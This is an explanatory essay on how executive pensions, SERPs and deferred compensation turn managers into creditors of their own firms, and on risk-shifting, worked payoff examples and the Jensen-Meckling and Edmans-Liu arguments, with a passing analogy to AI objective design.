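# Inside debt: executive pensions and deferred pay as incentives against long-run losses, and what they suggest for AI objectives

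## Why shareholders, creditors and managers want different amounts of risk

Large companies defer part of their senior managers' pay, for example as a pension or as a bonus held back for some years. Economists study deferred pay because it may change how much risk managers take with the company. This idea grew out of an older problem in corporate finance. Shareholders, creditors and managers gain and lose different amounts from the same decision, so they disagree about which risks are worth taking.

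### Who gets paid, and in what order

Companies raise money from outsiders mainly through debt and equity. Debt is a loan that gives the lender, or creditor, a right to a fixed sum on a fixed date, with interest, and nothing more however well the company does. Equity is ownership, which gives shareholders a right to whatever remains after the company has paid everybody else. A company with a lot of debt relative to its equity has high leverage.

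Shareholders also have limited liability. If the company cannot pay its debts, they lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors cannot claim their houses or savings. Jensen and Meckling (1976) argue in *Theory of the Firm* that without this protection, every shareholder would have to monitor both the company's debts and the wealth of the other shareholders, who would have to help pay them. Limited liability moves the risk that the company cannot pay to the creditors, who charge more interest for bearing it.

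A company defaults when it fails to make a payment it owes, and bankruptcy often follows. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2015), a guide from the US securities regulator, describes two routes. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy law, a trustee sells the company's assets and uses the money to pay its debts. Under Chapter 11, the company tries to reorganise and stay in business. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, tells investors that secured bondholders, whose loans are backed by particular assets, are paid first. Unsecured bondholders come next, then holders of subordinated debt, who accepted a later place, then preferred stockholders, and finally ordinary shareholders. Courts may not follow this order strictly. Jensen and Meckling had heard that they frequently leave shareholders something even when the assets do not cover the debts.

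Suppose for simplicity that there is one group of creditors and one of shareholders. Let V be what the company is worth on the day the debt falls due, and D what it owes. Creditors receive min(V, D), the smaller of the two amounts. Shareholders receive max(V − D, 0), which is the surplus if there is one and otherwise nothing. The two payments always add up to V. For a company that owes 60 (in millions, say) they come to this:

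| Company is worth | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 150 | 60 | 90 |

Creditors gain nothing more once the company's value passes 60, and they bear every unit of loss below that. A wider spread of outcomes can therefore only hurt them. Shareholders get nothing whether the company is worth 30 or 60, but they keep every unit above 60, so they gain from a wider spread. These preferences don't depend on a fear of risk, since even a creditor who cares only about the average payoff has reason to avoid a wider spread.

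Finance theorists also explain this with options. A call option is the right to buy something later at a price fixed today. It gains value when the possible outcomes are more spread out, because its holder can walk away from the bad ones. Jensen and Meckling, drawing on the option-pricing work of Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, treat the shareholders of an indebted company as holders of a call option, who may buy the company back from its creditors by paying D. A lecture slide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology rewrites the creditors' payoff, min(V, D), as D − max(D − V, 0), which is a risk-free loan minus an insurance policy. The creditors have in effect insured the shareholders against the company's collapse, and like any insurer, they dislike it when the insured party takes more risk.

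### A gamble at the creditors' expense

The company that owes 60 can choose between two projects. A safe project leaves it worth 100. A bad gamble leaves it worth 150 or 30 with equal chance, so 90 on average. Creditors get 60 from the safe project and either 60 or 30 from the gamble, an average of 45. Shareholders get 40 from the safe project and either 90 or nothing from the gamble, which also averages 45.

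The gamble therefore gains shareholders 5 and loses creditors 15, a net loss of 10. A manager paid only in shares takes it. This is called risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier project that benefits shareholders at creditors' expense, even when it lowers the company's total value. Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker with borrowed money and a very small stake of one's own, and add that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000.

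The temptation to choose the risky project grows with the company's debt. Had the company owed less than 50, its shareholders would have preferred the safe project. Tel Aviv University's *Topic 3*, a set of lecture notes on capital structure, works through a more general case. A risky project pays anything between 0 and 100 with equal likelihood, 50 on average, and a safe one pays a known amount. A company without debt takes the safe project whenever it pays more than 50. If the company owes D and acts for its shareholders, it takes the safe project only if that pays more than 50 + D²/200. A debt of 20 raises the threshold only to 52, but a debt of 60 raises it to 68.

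Eugene Fama and Merton Miller published a numerical example of the conflict between shareholders and creditors in 1972, but thought it probably unimportant in practice, because a project that earns more than it costs generally raises the value of the shares and makes the debt safer too. Jensen and Meckling replied that its importance was an empirical question, and that shareholders could sometimes gain from projects that reduce total value. The example company is one such case, but it doesn't show how common they are.

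Share options increase the temptation to gamble. An option pays only the amount by which the shares' value exceeds a set price. Suppose a manager holds options on all the company's equity at a set price of 40, which is what the equity is worth under the safe project. The safe project then makes the options worthless, while the gamble makes them worth 50 half the time, or 25 on average. Options can also lead a manager to take gambles that shareholders would reject. If a different gamble would leave the company worth 110 or 30 with equal probability, the equity would be worth 25 on average, so shareholders would prefer the safe project's 40. The manager would still gain from the gamble, because the options would be worth 5 on average instead of nothing.

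Creditors, by contrast, prefer too little risk. If a company worth 100 owes them 60, they will refuse a project that leaves it worth either 180 or 50 with equal chance. The project raises the company's average value to 115 but lowers the creditors' average repayment to 55. Jensen and Meckling note that creditors with enough control could force a company into projects so safe that its total value falls. A manager who thought purely as a creditor would also take too little risk.

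Managers' interests also differ from those of shareholders, because managers have salaries, reputations, and skills that may be worth less elsewhere. Jensen and Meckling observe that if creditors can dismiss the management in a bankruptcy, managers who earn more than they could in another job have some reason to avoid bankruptcy, even against the shareholders' interest. A company's failure also matters much less to an investor who owns shares in a hundred companies than to the manager of the one that failed. The pay contract therefore partly determines whether a manager's interests are closer to those of the shareholders or the creditors.

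### What creditors do about it

Lenders lose from the gamble only if they don't foresee it. If they do, they will pay only 45 for the company's promise of 60 (ignoring ordinary interest). A founder who sells that promise and keeps all the shares then has 45 from the lenders and shares worth 45, a total of 90. If the lenders could trust the founder to choose the safe project, they would pay 60 and the shares would be worth 40, a total of 100. The founder therefore bears the whole loss of 10, and would gladly pay something less than 10 to make a commitment to the safe project credible.

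Lenders can charge more interest to compensate for the risk that a company will gamble, but the higher rate also makes gambling more attractive to shareholders. If the company needs 60 from its lenders and they expect it to gamble, they will demand a promise of 90, because receiving 90 half the time and 30 half the time averages 60. Once the company owes 90, the safe project leaves its shareholders with 10, while the gamble leaves them with 30 on average. The advantage of gambling has therefore grown from 5 to 20.

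Covenants are conditions in the loan contract, which commonly restrict dividends and further borrowing or require the company to keep a minimum of working capital. Limits on borrowing help protect existing lenders from owners who would take value from them by issuing new debt, a problem Perla, Pflueger and Szkup (2023) analyse. When owners pay for a new investment with new debt, the company defaults earlier. Part of what it had promised its earlier lenders becomes a claim in bankruptcy that the owners can sell to the new lenders, so the owners invest too much.

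A covenant against risk itself is much harder to write. It would have to cover most of what the company does in great detail, and would sometimes block good projects along with bad ones. Managers make decisions continuously, and Jensen and Meckling conclude that creditors could hardly specify them all in advance without running the company themselves. Partial covenants can still be worth their cost. If monitoring that costs 3 ensured that the company chose the safe project in the example, the founder would end up with 97 instead of 90. For the same reason, managers can benefit from offering audited accounts before anybody demands them.

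Collateral gives a lender a claim on particular assets, so secured creditors take less risk than others (FindLaw). But it leaves unsecured lenders with fewer assets left to claim, and it may not change the manager's reasons for gambling. In the model in *Collateral and Capital Structure* (Rampini and Viswanathan, 2013), companies must back their promises to pay, including those in hedging contracts, with tangible assets. Borrowing and hedging therefore draw on the same limited assets, and the companies most short of funds hedge less.

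### Two measures of the danger

Research on this subject commonly uses two measures of how close a company is to failing. One is distance to default, the number of standard deviations by which a company's asset value would have to fall for it to default (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread). A company with assets of 100, debts of 60 and a yearly standard deviation of 20 is two standard deviations from default. The bad gamble has an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 60, so it would leave the company only half a standard deviation from default. In practice, analysts often set the default point below total debt, at short-term debt plus half of long-term debt, because a company can usually survive for a while without the means to repay loans that are not yet due.

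The CDS spread is a market price. A credit default swap, or CDS, is a contract that compensates its buyer if a company defaults, and the spread is its yearly price as a percentage of the debt insured. At a spread of 2%, insuring $100 of the company's debt costs $2 a year. If lenders would lose half their money in a default, that spread implies a yearly chance of default of about 4%. The actual chance is somewhat lower, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk. Both measures respond to bad luck as well as to managers' choices. A company that loses its customers moves closer to default even if its managers have done nothing rash.

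### Whether indebted companies really take more risk

Studies disagree on whether risk-taking rises steadily with debt, as the theory predicts. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, list thirteen earlier studies, of which four found that more leverage goes with more risk-taking, four found the opposite and three found no relation. One of the first four found signs of risk-shifting in the investments of distressed companies. One of the second four found that oil firms cut the risk of their investments as they approached distress. The remaining two studies found a relation that changes direction. Berg and Heider describe a third of the literature as evidence for a U-shape, but this is an overstatement, since one of those two studies found something closer to an inverted U, with moderately indebted companies adding risk after a hurricane while highly indebted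 ones did not.

Their own data are better evidence. They use accounts from 2010 to 2019, with 36,328 yearly observations of listed US companies and 1,382,044 of listed and private European ones, and leave out financial firms. They sort companies by how far their leverage is above or below their industry's average, and measure how widely the next year's return on assets varies within each group. On both continents the spread is greatest among companies with very little or very much debt, and about half as large in between. This is a correlation, and among companies with little debt the causation may run the other way, since a business with erratic profits has good reason to borrow little. The measure also compares companies with one another, so it reflects differences between them as well as the risks each one chose.

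Berg and Heider explain the dip in the middle by letting the company choose more than once. Their company has assets of 100 and debt of 70, which it must renew after one period. It can play safe or take a risk that adds or subtracts 20, and bankruptcy would cost 10. If it takes the risk in the first period and wins, the owner's stake is worth 50. If it loses, its assets fall to 80 and the owner has only 10 at stake. The new lenders expect her to gamble, so they demand a repayment of 90 on a loan of 70, which leaves her stake worth 5. The average of 50 and 5 is 27.5, compared with 30 if she plays safe in the first period. She avoids the risk because she could no longer borrow cheaply after a loss.

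In this model, an owner whose stake is 40 or more, enough to absorb two losses in a row, is indifferent to risk. An owner who could absorb only one loss avoids risk, and an owner who could not absorb even one gambles if anyone will lend to her. The owner who could absorb only one loss can be so cautious that she turns down a risky project that is better on average.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The moderately indebted owner chooses safety only if the debt is short-term, and gambles if the loan lasts two periods. The advantage of safety, 2.5 here, is a quarter of the cost of bankruptcy, so it shrinks as that cost falls. Jensen and Meckling cite a study of eleven railroad bankruptcies in which legal and administrative costs averaged 2.5% of the company's value three years before bankruptcy, but that figure excludes lost customers and managers' time.

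Debt therefore does not always lead to risk-shifting. The theory predicts it most firmly where the owners have little left to lose and need no new loan soon, and even there the manager's own incentives matter. Bo Becker and Per Strömberg, in a study listed by Berg and Heider, found that highly indebted companies reduced their risk when managers had less reason to favour shareholders over creditors.

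Inside debt is money that a company owes its own managers, chiefly unfunded pensions and deferred pay, and it gives the people who choose the company's projects a creditor's stake in the results. Edmans and Liu (2011) argue in *Inside Debt* that its value depends on both whether the company goes bankrupt and how much is left if it does, so a manager who holds enough of it loses by taking a bad gamble. An AI objective that rewards success and scores every failure as zero creates a similar problem, because it has the same payoff shape as a share in an indebted company.

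## How executive pensions and deferred pay make a manager a lender

A manager becomes a lender by working now for money that the company will pay years later. American companies promise this money through ordinary pensions, supplemental executive retirement plans (SERPs) and deferred compensation plans. Ordinary pensions largely survive the company's bankruptcy, but SERPs and deferred bonuses may not.

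### What the company owes

An ordinary pension pays a yearly sum for life, usually based on pay and length of service. Most are "tax-qualified", meaning they meet conditions in the US tax code, such as benefiting ordinary workers as well as executives. In return, the company can deduct its contributions from its taxable income immediately, while the employee pays income tax only when the pension arrives. The contributions go into a separate fund that the company's creditors cannot claim, and a federal agency, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, insures the pensions up to a limit. WTW (2026), an advisory firm, estimates that the plans of 349 large US companies held 104% of what they needed at the end of 2025. A manager with only such a pension would lose little of it in a bankruptcy, and would therefore have little reason to think like a creditor.

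The tax code also limits the size of these pensions. In 2019, a pension could pay at most $225,000 a year, and its formula could count no more than $280,000 of yearly pay, according to *Private Pensions* (2020), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Many companies therefore promised their executives a second pension with no legal limit. These second pensions are often called supplemental executive retirement plans (SERPs), but ThinkAdvisor (2014), a trade publication, distinguishes two kinds. Restoration plans pay what the ordinary plan would have paid without the limits, while SERPs in the narrow sense are more generous than the ordinary plan.

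A company usually pays a SERP out of its general assets, not from a dedicated fund. Neither federal insurance nor the federal rules on pension funding apply. According to the US Department of Labor, Congress exempted these plans from the funding rules because it expected senior people to be able to negotiate their own terms.

In a deferred compensation plan, the executive gives up part of a salary or bonus now, and the company promises to pay it later with some return. Wei and Yermack (2009), in *Stockholder and Bondholder Reactions To Revelations of Large CEO Inside Debt Holdings*, describe this as lending money back to the firm. The return may be a fixed rate of interest, but most plans let the executive choose from a menu of stock and bond funds, and the company adjusts the account by whatever those funds gain or lose. The company doesn't have to buy the funds, because the account is only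 a record of what it owes the executive.

Some plans also offer the company's own shares. An executive who chooses them holds something closer to inside equity, because the balance falls whenever the share price does. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* warns that this option, together with the freedom to withdraw money before retirement, could weaken or cancel the creditor's incentive.

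| | Ordinary pension | SERP | Deferred compensation plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the money | A separate fund, which the company must support | The company | The company |
| How much | A formula sets it, within legal limits | A formula sets it, with no legal limit | The pay given up, plus the return on it |
| When it arrives | From retirement until death | From retirement, yearly or as one sum | On leaving the company, or on a date fixed in advance |
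| When the executive pays income tax | On receiving the money | On receiving the money | On receiving the money |
| When the company deducts the cost | On paying into the fund | When the executive receives the money | When the executive receives the money |
| What remains in bankruptcy | The fund, plus federal insurance up to a limit | An unsecured creditor's share | An unsecured creditor's share |

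If unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, an executive owed $10 million through a SERP receives $3 million. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2011), several prominent chief executives lost much of their pensions or deferred pay when their firms failed in the financial crisis. The financial journalist Gerelyn Terzo writes in *Executives Are Deferring Unlimited Compensation Tax-Free* that executives at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

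### Why the promise stays unfunded

Tax law discourages companies from protecting executives' deferred pay against default. As GAO explains, an executive can postpone income tax on deferred pay only if the company's promise is "unfunded and unsecured", leaving the executive with no better rights in bankruptcy than a general unsecured creditor. If the company moves the money out of its creditors' reach, the executive generally owes tax on it before receiving it.

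The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the company also has to wait for its deduction. Suppose an executive earns a bonus of $100,000 and pays income tax at 37%, while the company pays 21%, and both can earn 5% interest a year. If the executive takes the bonus now, $63,000 remains after tax. It earns 3.15% a year after tax and grows to about $85,900 in ten years. If the executive defers the bonus for ten years, the company pays tax on the interest at its lower rate, so it can credit the account with 3.95% a year and be no worse off than if it had paid the bonus at once. The balance reaches about $147,300, which leaves about $92,800 after income tax.

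The gain of $6,900 comes entirely from the lower tax on the interest. Most of it would disappear for shares held long term, because the top federal rate on an individual's long-term gains is 20%, close to the company's 21%. Executives who expect a lower tax rate in retirement gain more. In an example from Terzo, someone who defers $300,000 when their tax rate is 37% and receives it when their rate is 24% saves $39,000.

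Many companies do set money aside in a rabbi trust, named after a 1980 tax ruling on a trust for a rabbi. The company cannot take its contributions back, which protects executives if new owners or a hostile board do not want to pay them. But if the company becomes insolvent, its creditors can claim the trust's assets, and the executives have no priority over other creditors. Because of this exposure, executives owe no immediate tax on the money, and their reason to avoid bankruptcy remains almost intact. A company can instead use a "secular" trust, which its creditors cannot reach, but the tax treatment is worse and such trusts are rare. In a 2025 survey by the Plan Sponsor Council of America, an employers' association, two-thirds of respondents had set assets aside for their deferred compensation plans, and 90.6% of those used a rabbi trust (PLANADVISER, *NQDC Plan Participation Hits New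 Heights*).

The tax code also restricts when managers can call in their loans. Congress added Section 409A in 2004, after a House committee concluded that some executives had too much control over pay they had not yet been taxed on. An executive must now generally choose to defer pay by 31 December of the year before earning it. The plan may pay out only at certain times, chiefly when the executive leaves the company, becomes disabled or dies, on a date fixed in advance, or upon a change of control or an unforeseeable emergency. Senior executives of listed companies must wait six months after leaving to be paid.

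With few exceptions, the company cannot pay early. An executive who wants the money later than planned has to request the change at least twelve months before the payment date and accept a delay of at least five years. In Terzo's example, an executive who is due a lump sum at 62 but would prefer it at 65 must make the request by 61 and wait until 67 for the money. If a plan breaks the rules, the executive immediately owes income tax on all deferred pay that no longer depends on further work, plus an extra 20% of that amount and a charge for the late tax.

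A bondholder who expects a default can sell the bond, but Section 409A usually makes a manager wait for deferred pay, so the manager remains a creditor when the company is in trouble. Under the same section, if a company in bankruptcy sponsors an ordinary pension plan and sets money aside to protect its top executives' deferred pay, those executives owe tax on that money immediately. Amounts deferred before 2005 are generally exempt from these rules.

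### What a pension is worth

Until 2007 US companies did not have to report the value of their executives' pensions, so researchers had to work it out. Sundaram and Yermack (2005), in *Pay Me Later*, did this for the chief executives of 237 Fortune 500 companies between 1996 and 2002. Most of the pensions followed the same formula:

Yearly pension X = average final pay × M × S

Average final pay usually covers the last three or five years and nearly always includes bonuses, but rarely shares. M is a multiplier of about 1.5% to 2%, and S is the number of years of service. Companies often cap M × S at 50% or 60%, so many long-serving executives retire on 60% of their final pay. Some negotiate better terms, such as Paul O'Neill, who earned two years of service for every year he worked as chief executive of Alcoa.

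To find what the pension is worth today, Sundaram and Yermack add up the future payments and reduce each one for the chance that the manager dies first and for the time until it arrives:

Value today = the sum of p(n) × X / (1 + d)ⁿ over all years n in which the manager could receive a payment

Here p(n) is the probability that the manager will be alive n years from now, and d is the company's borrowing rate. The sum starts at the age when the company first pays a full pension (65 in about three-quarters of cases), or at the manager's current age if that is higher.

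Take a manager who joined a company at 35 and can draw a full pension at 65. Average final pay is $2 million, the multiplier is 2%, and the company borrows at 6%. To keep the survival odds simple, suppose that the manager's chance of reaching 65 is 90% at age 55 and rises by one percentage point a year, and that the chance of still being alive after 65 falls evenly to zero at 100. The pension then develops like this:

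| Age | Years of service | Yearly pension earned so far | Value today of each yearly $1 | Value of the pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 20 | $0.8 million | $5.20 | $4.2 million |
| 60 | 25 | $1.0 million | $7.35 | $7.3 million |
| 65 | 30 | $1.2 million | $10.35 | $12.4 million |

The pension's value triples in ten years even though the manager gets no pay rise. Ten more years of service increase the yearly pension by half, and each dollar of it doubles in value because payment is closer and the manager is more likely to live to collect it. The pension gains about $0.5 million in value in the year after the manager turns 55, and about $1.2 million in the year before retirement.

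A pay rise makes the pension's value grow faster, because the formula applies the new salary to every year of service, including those when the manager earned less. If average pay reached $2.5 million by age 65, the pension would be worth $15.5 million. Sundaram and Yermack estimate that one extra dollar of pay in a single year adds about 48 cents to the value of a typical pension at 55 and about $1.10 at 65.

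The pension's value stops climbing once the full pension becomes available. If the manager in the example works another year, he or she loses a $1.2 million pension payment, and under a 60% cap the later payments don't grow to make up for it unless pay rises. Chief executives respond to this loss. Among 63-year-olds, 8% left voluntarily each year if their full pension was not yet available, compared with 27% if it was. Mandatory retirement ages probably explain part of the gap, since companies tend to set them at the age when the full pension becomes available. Chief executives who stayed past that age received about 50 cents in extra cash pay for each dollar of pension they gave up.

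The pension's value depends on the company's borrowing rate, which reflects the risk of default. If lenders came to doubt the company and its rate rose from 6% to 10%, the pension's value would fall from $12.4 million to $9.6 million before the company had missed a payment. Sundaram and Yermack criticise an earlier study by Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson because it appeared to value executives' pensions at the prices insurance companies charge for similar incomes. This method treats the pensions as fully funded, so it probably overstates their value.

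### Jack Welch at General Electric

Jack Welch retired as chief executive of General Electric in September 2001. At the end of 1993, when he was 58, his pension was worth $15.3 million by Sundaram and Yermack's estimate. By the end of 2001 it was worth $145.6 million, and the company also owed him $24.8 million in deferred pay, for a total of $170.4 million. His pension grew more than ninefold over the period, while his salary and bonus roughly quadrupled. In each of his last five working years, the additional pension he earned was worth more than his salary and bonus together, including $24.8 million in 2000, when his cash pay was $16.7 million.

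This was a large loan to one company, but Welch's shares and options in it were worth far more, about $1.2 billion at the end of 2000 and $639 million a year later. His ratio of debt to equity was 0.12 in 2000 and 0.27 in 2001, against 0.42 and 0.59 for General Electric. By this measure he was still closer to the shareholders than to the creditors. His ratio rose mostly because the value of his equity nearly halved in 2001, while the company's debt to him grew by 28%. A manager can therefore become more of a creditor without any change in the pay contract.

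Sundaram and Yermack suggest that General Electric may have given Welch large equity awards in his last years, including one of $106 million in 2000, partly to offset the caution that his pension would otherwise have encouraged, but they offer no direct evidence. They find that the balance between his debt and equity was fairly typical of chief executives, although his pension was by far the largest in their sample.

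### How much companies owe their chief executives

The average pension in the 237 companies was worth $4.5 million, and the median $2.7 million. The average rises steeply with age, as in the worked example, from $1.5 million at 51 to more than $10 million at 65. The *Journal of Finance* version of *Pay Me Later* (Sundaram and Yermack, 2007) reports that yearly increases in pensions made up about 10% of chief executives' pay, and about 13% between the ages of 61 and 65. The working paper put the share at only 4% for those in their late forties.

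Most chief executives still held much more equity than debt. According to the working paper, only 13% had a higher debt-to-equity ratio than their company. The proportion was 5% among those aged 46 to 50 and 22% among those aged 61 to 65. These figures are probably somewhat low because they leave out deferred pay, which companies then disclosed very little about.

Wei and Yermack used the first reports filed under new disclosure rules that took effect in early 2007. They examined 231 companies that had publicly traded bonds and owed their chief executives at least some inside debt. The average amount was $9.5 million and the median $5.0 million, and 45% of the chief executives had a higher debt-to-equity ratio than their company, compared with 13% in the older sample. Leaving out people with no inside debt explains only a small part of the increase. About 23% of the observations in the older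 sample had no pension, and excluding them would have raised the 13% to about 17%. The rest of the increase must come from the inclusion of deferred pay and from differences between the companies and years.

The amounts were also very uneven. GAO found that by 2017, more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms had executive retirement plans, a term that covers both SERPs and deferred compensation. These companies owed almost 2,300 top executives about $13 billion. Chief executives were owed an average of about $14 million. Across the five or so highest-ranking executives at each company, the average was $5.7 million, but the median was $1.3 million. The figures cover only part of the total because private companies generally do not have to disclose these debts.

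### From pensions to accounts

Large companies have been moving away from SERPs for two decades. In a Clark Consulting survey of 180 large employers, the share with SERPs fell from 83% in 2004 to 67% in 2007, while about 95% had deferred compensation or similar plans (ThinkAdvisor, 2007). When companies among the 200 largest froze or closed their executives' ordinary pensions, they often replaced the promise of a lifelong income with an account. By 2017 about 30% of the large companies with executive retirement plans still offered a formula-based pension, and industry experts told GAO that the number had been falling.

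However, in *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, Tonello, Hodgson and colleagues find from companies' 2025 filings that pensions are still the most common perk for S&P 500 chief executives, ahead of company jet use, which nearly 44% receive. They do not separate SERPs from other pensions, so SERPs alone could be considerably less common.

In the survey that PLANADVISER describes, 69.8% of eligible executives took part in a deferred compensation plan in 2025, up from 61.2% the year before. Participants deferred an average of 10% of their salary and 23% of their bonus. These percentages cover only people whose employer offers a plan, and only about 6.5% of employees at those employers qualify, according to a 2025 survey that Terzo cites.

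Employers mostly offer the plans to recruit and keep staff. In the 2025 survey, 85.9% said they wanted a competitive benefits package, and attracting and retaining key people was also the main reason in a WTW survey of 396 employers (Fortune, 2023). The incentive the plans give managers as creditors seems to be largely a by-product of the tax rules, and it may not match what a company's lenders would want.

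The move to accounts also gives managers more say over how much they lend. A SERP grows with every year of service, whether or not the manager trusts the company to pay. An executive with a deferred compensation plan decides each year how much new pay to defer, and can stop adding to the loan from the following year if they begin to doubt the company's future.

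## How much debt a manager should hold

The inside debt that results from tax rules and executives' own choices could easily be too small or too large. Economists have had a benchmark for judging the amount since 1976. While Jensen and Meckling were working on their theory, their colleague David Henderson asked why it ignored managers who lend to their own company. They could not yet fit this into their formal analysis, but they gave a short answer near the end of the paper.

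### The same fraction of the debt as of the equity

Their answer was that a manager should hold the same fraction of the company's debt as of its equity. They write the condition as

B_i / S_i = B_o / S_o

where B_i and S_i are the values of the debt and shares that the manager holds, and B_o and S_o are the values of those that outsiders hold. If the manager of such a company moves a dollar from the creditors to the shareholders, one holding gains exactly what the other loses.

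To apply this to the example company, let α be the manager's fraction of the equity and β the manager's fraction of the debt:

Manager's payoff = α × max(V − D, 0) + β × min(V, D)

If α and β are equal, the payoff is α × V, because the two claims always add up to the company's value. The manager then prefers the project with the highest average value, as an owner of the whole company would.

The company owes 60 million and can choose the safe project or the bad gamble. Suppose it can also choose a good gamble, which leaves it worth 180 million or 40 million with equal chance.

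| Project | Average value | Shareholders' average | Creditors' average | Manager's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project (100) | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40α + 60β |
| Bad gamble (150 or 30) | 90 | 45 | 45 | 45α + 45β |
| Good gamble (180 or 40) | 110 | 60 | 50 | 60α + 50β |

Compared with the safe project, the bad gamble gains the manager 5α and costs 15β, so the manager refuses it when β/α exceeds 1/3. The good gamble gains 20α and costs 10β, so the manager refuses it when β/α exceeds 2. The manager therefore chooses correctly in both cases at any ratio between 1/3 and 2, including when the two fractions are equal. A manager with 10% of the shares would choose correctly with anything from $2 million to $12 million of the debt.

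The range is wide because one gamble is clearly bad and the other clearly good. It narrows when the gambles are worth nearly as much as the safe project. A gamble that leaves the company worth 150 or 48 averages 99, slightly less than the safe project, and the manager refuses it only if β/α exceeds 5/6. One that leaves 150 or 52 averages 101, and the manager accepts it only if β/α is below 5/4. Only a manager who holds equal fractions of the debt and the equity will choose correctly for every possible project. A small departure from equal fractions does little harm, though, because it leads to wrong choices only between projects of nearly equal value.

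The ratio β/α is relative leverage, the manager's own debt-to-equity ratio divided by the company's. Jack Welch's was about 0.29 at the end of 2000 and 0.46 a year later. A manager of the example company would take the bad gamble at the first ratio and refuse it at the second.

Jensen and Meckling also warn that a manager who holds relatively more debt than equity gains by making the company safer at the shareholders' expense. They thought this might explain the common complaint that managers of large listed companies are too cautious, and they saw share options as one remedy. For example, a manager with 10% of the shares and 25% of the debt expects 19 from the safe project and 18.5 from the good gamble, and so chooses the safe project. Options on 5% of the equity, with an exercise price of 40, add 2 to the good gamble, and the manager takes it. They add only 1.25 to the bad gamble, bringing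 it to 17, so the manager still rejects it.

All of this assumes the manager cares only about averages. With 10% of both claims, the manager is sure of $10 million from the safe project, and gets either $18 million or $4 million from the good gamble. Someone whose wealth is mostly in the company may well prefer the sure $10 million. Jensen and Meckling cite a study in which spreading money across 40 randomly chosen shares removed about 55% of the risk of holding one, and a manager who must keep a large stake in one company gives up that protection. A manager who dislikes risk may therefore be too cautious even with equal fractions, and will want extra pay for holding them.

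### A wage is partly a debt claim

Jensen and Meckling did not think large companies commonly had their managers hold equal fractions of the company's debt and equity. One reason they suggested is that a wage already works partly like debt, since the manager may lose it if the company goes bankrupt.

Suppose a manager holds 10% of the shares and no debt, and the job is worth W more than the best alternative. If the company defaults, the manager loses W. The safe project is then worth 4 + W to the manager and the bad gamble 4.5 + W/2, so the manager refuses the bad gamble once W exceeds 1. The good gamble is worth 6 + W/2, so the manager refuses it too once W exceeds 4. A well-paid manager with no debt in the company can therefore be as cautious as one who holds too much of it.

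Jensen and Meckling could not say how much debt a wage is equivalent to. In the example, the equivalent amount depends on the project. A job worth $1 million deters the bad gamble as much as $2 million of debt does, but a job worth $4 million deters the good gamble as much as $12 million of debt does. The ratios differ because the manager loses the whole job in any default, while a creditor loses half the money when the bad gamble fails and only a third when the good one does.

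### A bonus for survival

A company could create the same effect deliberately by promising a bonus that it pays only if it stays solvent. *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2010) lists several such proposals, including a bonus contract that James Brander and Michel Poitevin suggested in 1992. For the example company, a bonus of between $1 million and $4 million would lead a manager with 10% of the shares to make both choices correctly, just as the job does.

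Edmans and Liu argue that inside debt is better than a survival bonus, which gives the manager no reason to care how bad a failure is. In an interview with the online journal Knowledge at Wharton, Edmans points out that the manager loses the bonus whether creditors recover 80 cents on the dollar or 10.

Suppose the safe project is no longer available, and the company must choose between two gambles that each fail half the time. A careful one leaves the company worth 150 if it succeeds and 48 if it fails, an average of 99. A reckless one leaves it worth 160 or 6, an average of 83. After a failure, creditors recover 80 cents on the dollar with the careful gamble and 10 cents with the reckless one.

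With 10% of the shares and a survival bonus of X, the manager expects 4.5 + X/2 from the careful gamble and 5 + X/2 from the reckless one. The bonus adds the same amount to both, so the manager chooses the reckless gamble however large the bonus is. A manager who instead holds 10% of the shares and 10% of the debt expects 9.9 from the careful gamble and 8.3 from the reckless one. The manager chooses the careful gamble whenever β/α, the fraction of the debt they hold divided by the fraction of the shares they hold, is above 5/21, or about 0.24.

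In *Essays in financial economics*, an earlier version of the argument, Edmans extends it to the perks of office and the manager's reputation, which also depend less than debt does on how much value is left after the company fails. Reputation is probably the weakest case, since people may judge a manager who repaid creditors almost nothing more harshly than one who repaid most of what the company owed.

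The difference matters most when the company is already in trouble. The manager's shares are then worth almost nothing, and Edmans describes a temptation to "gamble for resurrection". A survival bonus could even do harm if the manager sells good assets cheaply to keep the company alive until the payment date.

Inside debt protects creditors in this way only if it loses value along with their claims. Edmans notes that pensions may pay out differently from a company's secured debt, and he considers paying managers in bonds more direct. AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in the financial crisis, adopted a similar approach in 2010, paying bonuses in units whose value was based 80% on its junior debt and 20% on its ordinary shares.

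Junior debt has its own weakness, because it takes losses before other debt. If 20 of the example company's 60 of debt were junior, the junior debt would be worth nothing if the company failed and was worth less than 40. A manager who held only junior debt would not care whether the company ended up worth 35 or 5.

### Why effort changes the answer

So far the manager has only chosen between projects. Edmans and Liu also let the manager choose how hard to work, where extra effort is unpleasant but makes the company more valuable. They conclude that holding equal fractions of the company's debt and equity is usually inefficient, and that most companies should give their managers a larger fraction of the equity than of the debt.

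The example company shows why. Let it be worth 100 if it survives and 30 if it fails, and suppose that extra effort adds 10 in either case. The company can spend $1 million on giving the manager shares or on giving the manager some of its debt, each at its fair value. The reward for effort is then:

| Chance of failure | Reward if paid in shares | Reward if paid in debt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $250,000 | $0 |
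| 50% | $250,000 | $111,000 |
| 90% | $250,000 | $273,000 |

When the company is certain to survive, its creditors receive 60 with or without the manager's extra effort. The whole improvement goes to shareholders, so holding debt gives the manager no reason to work harder.

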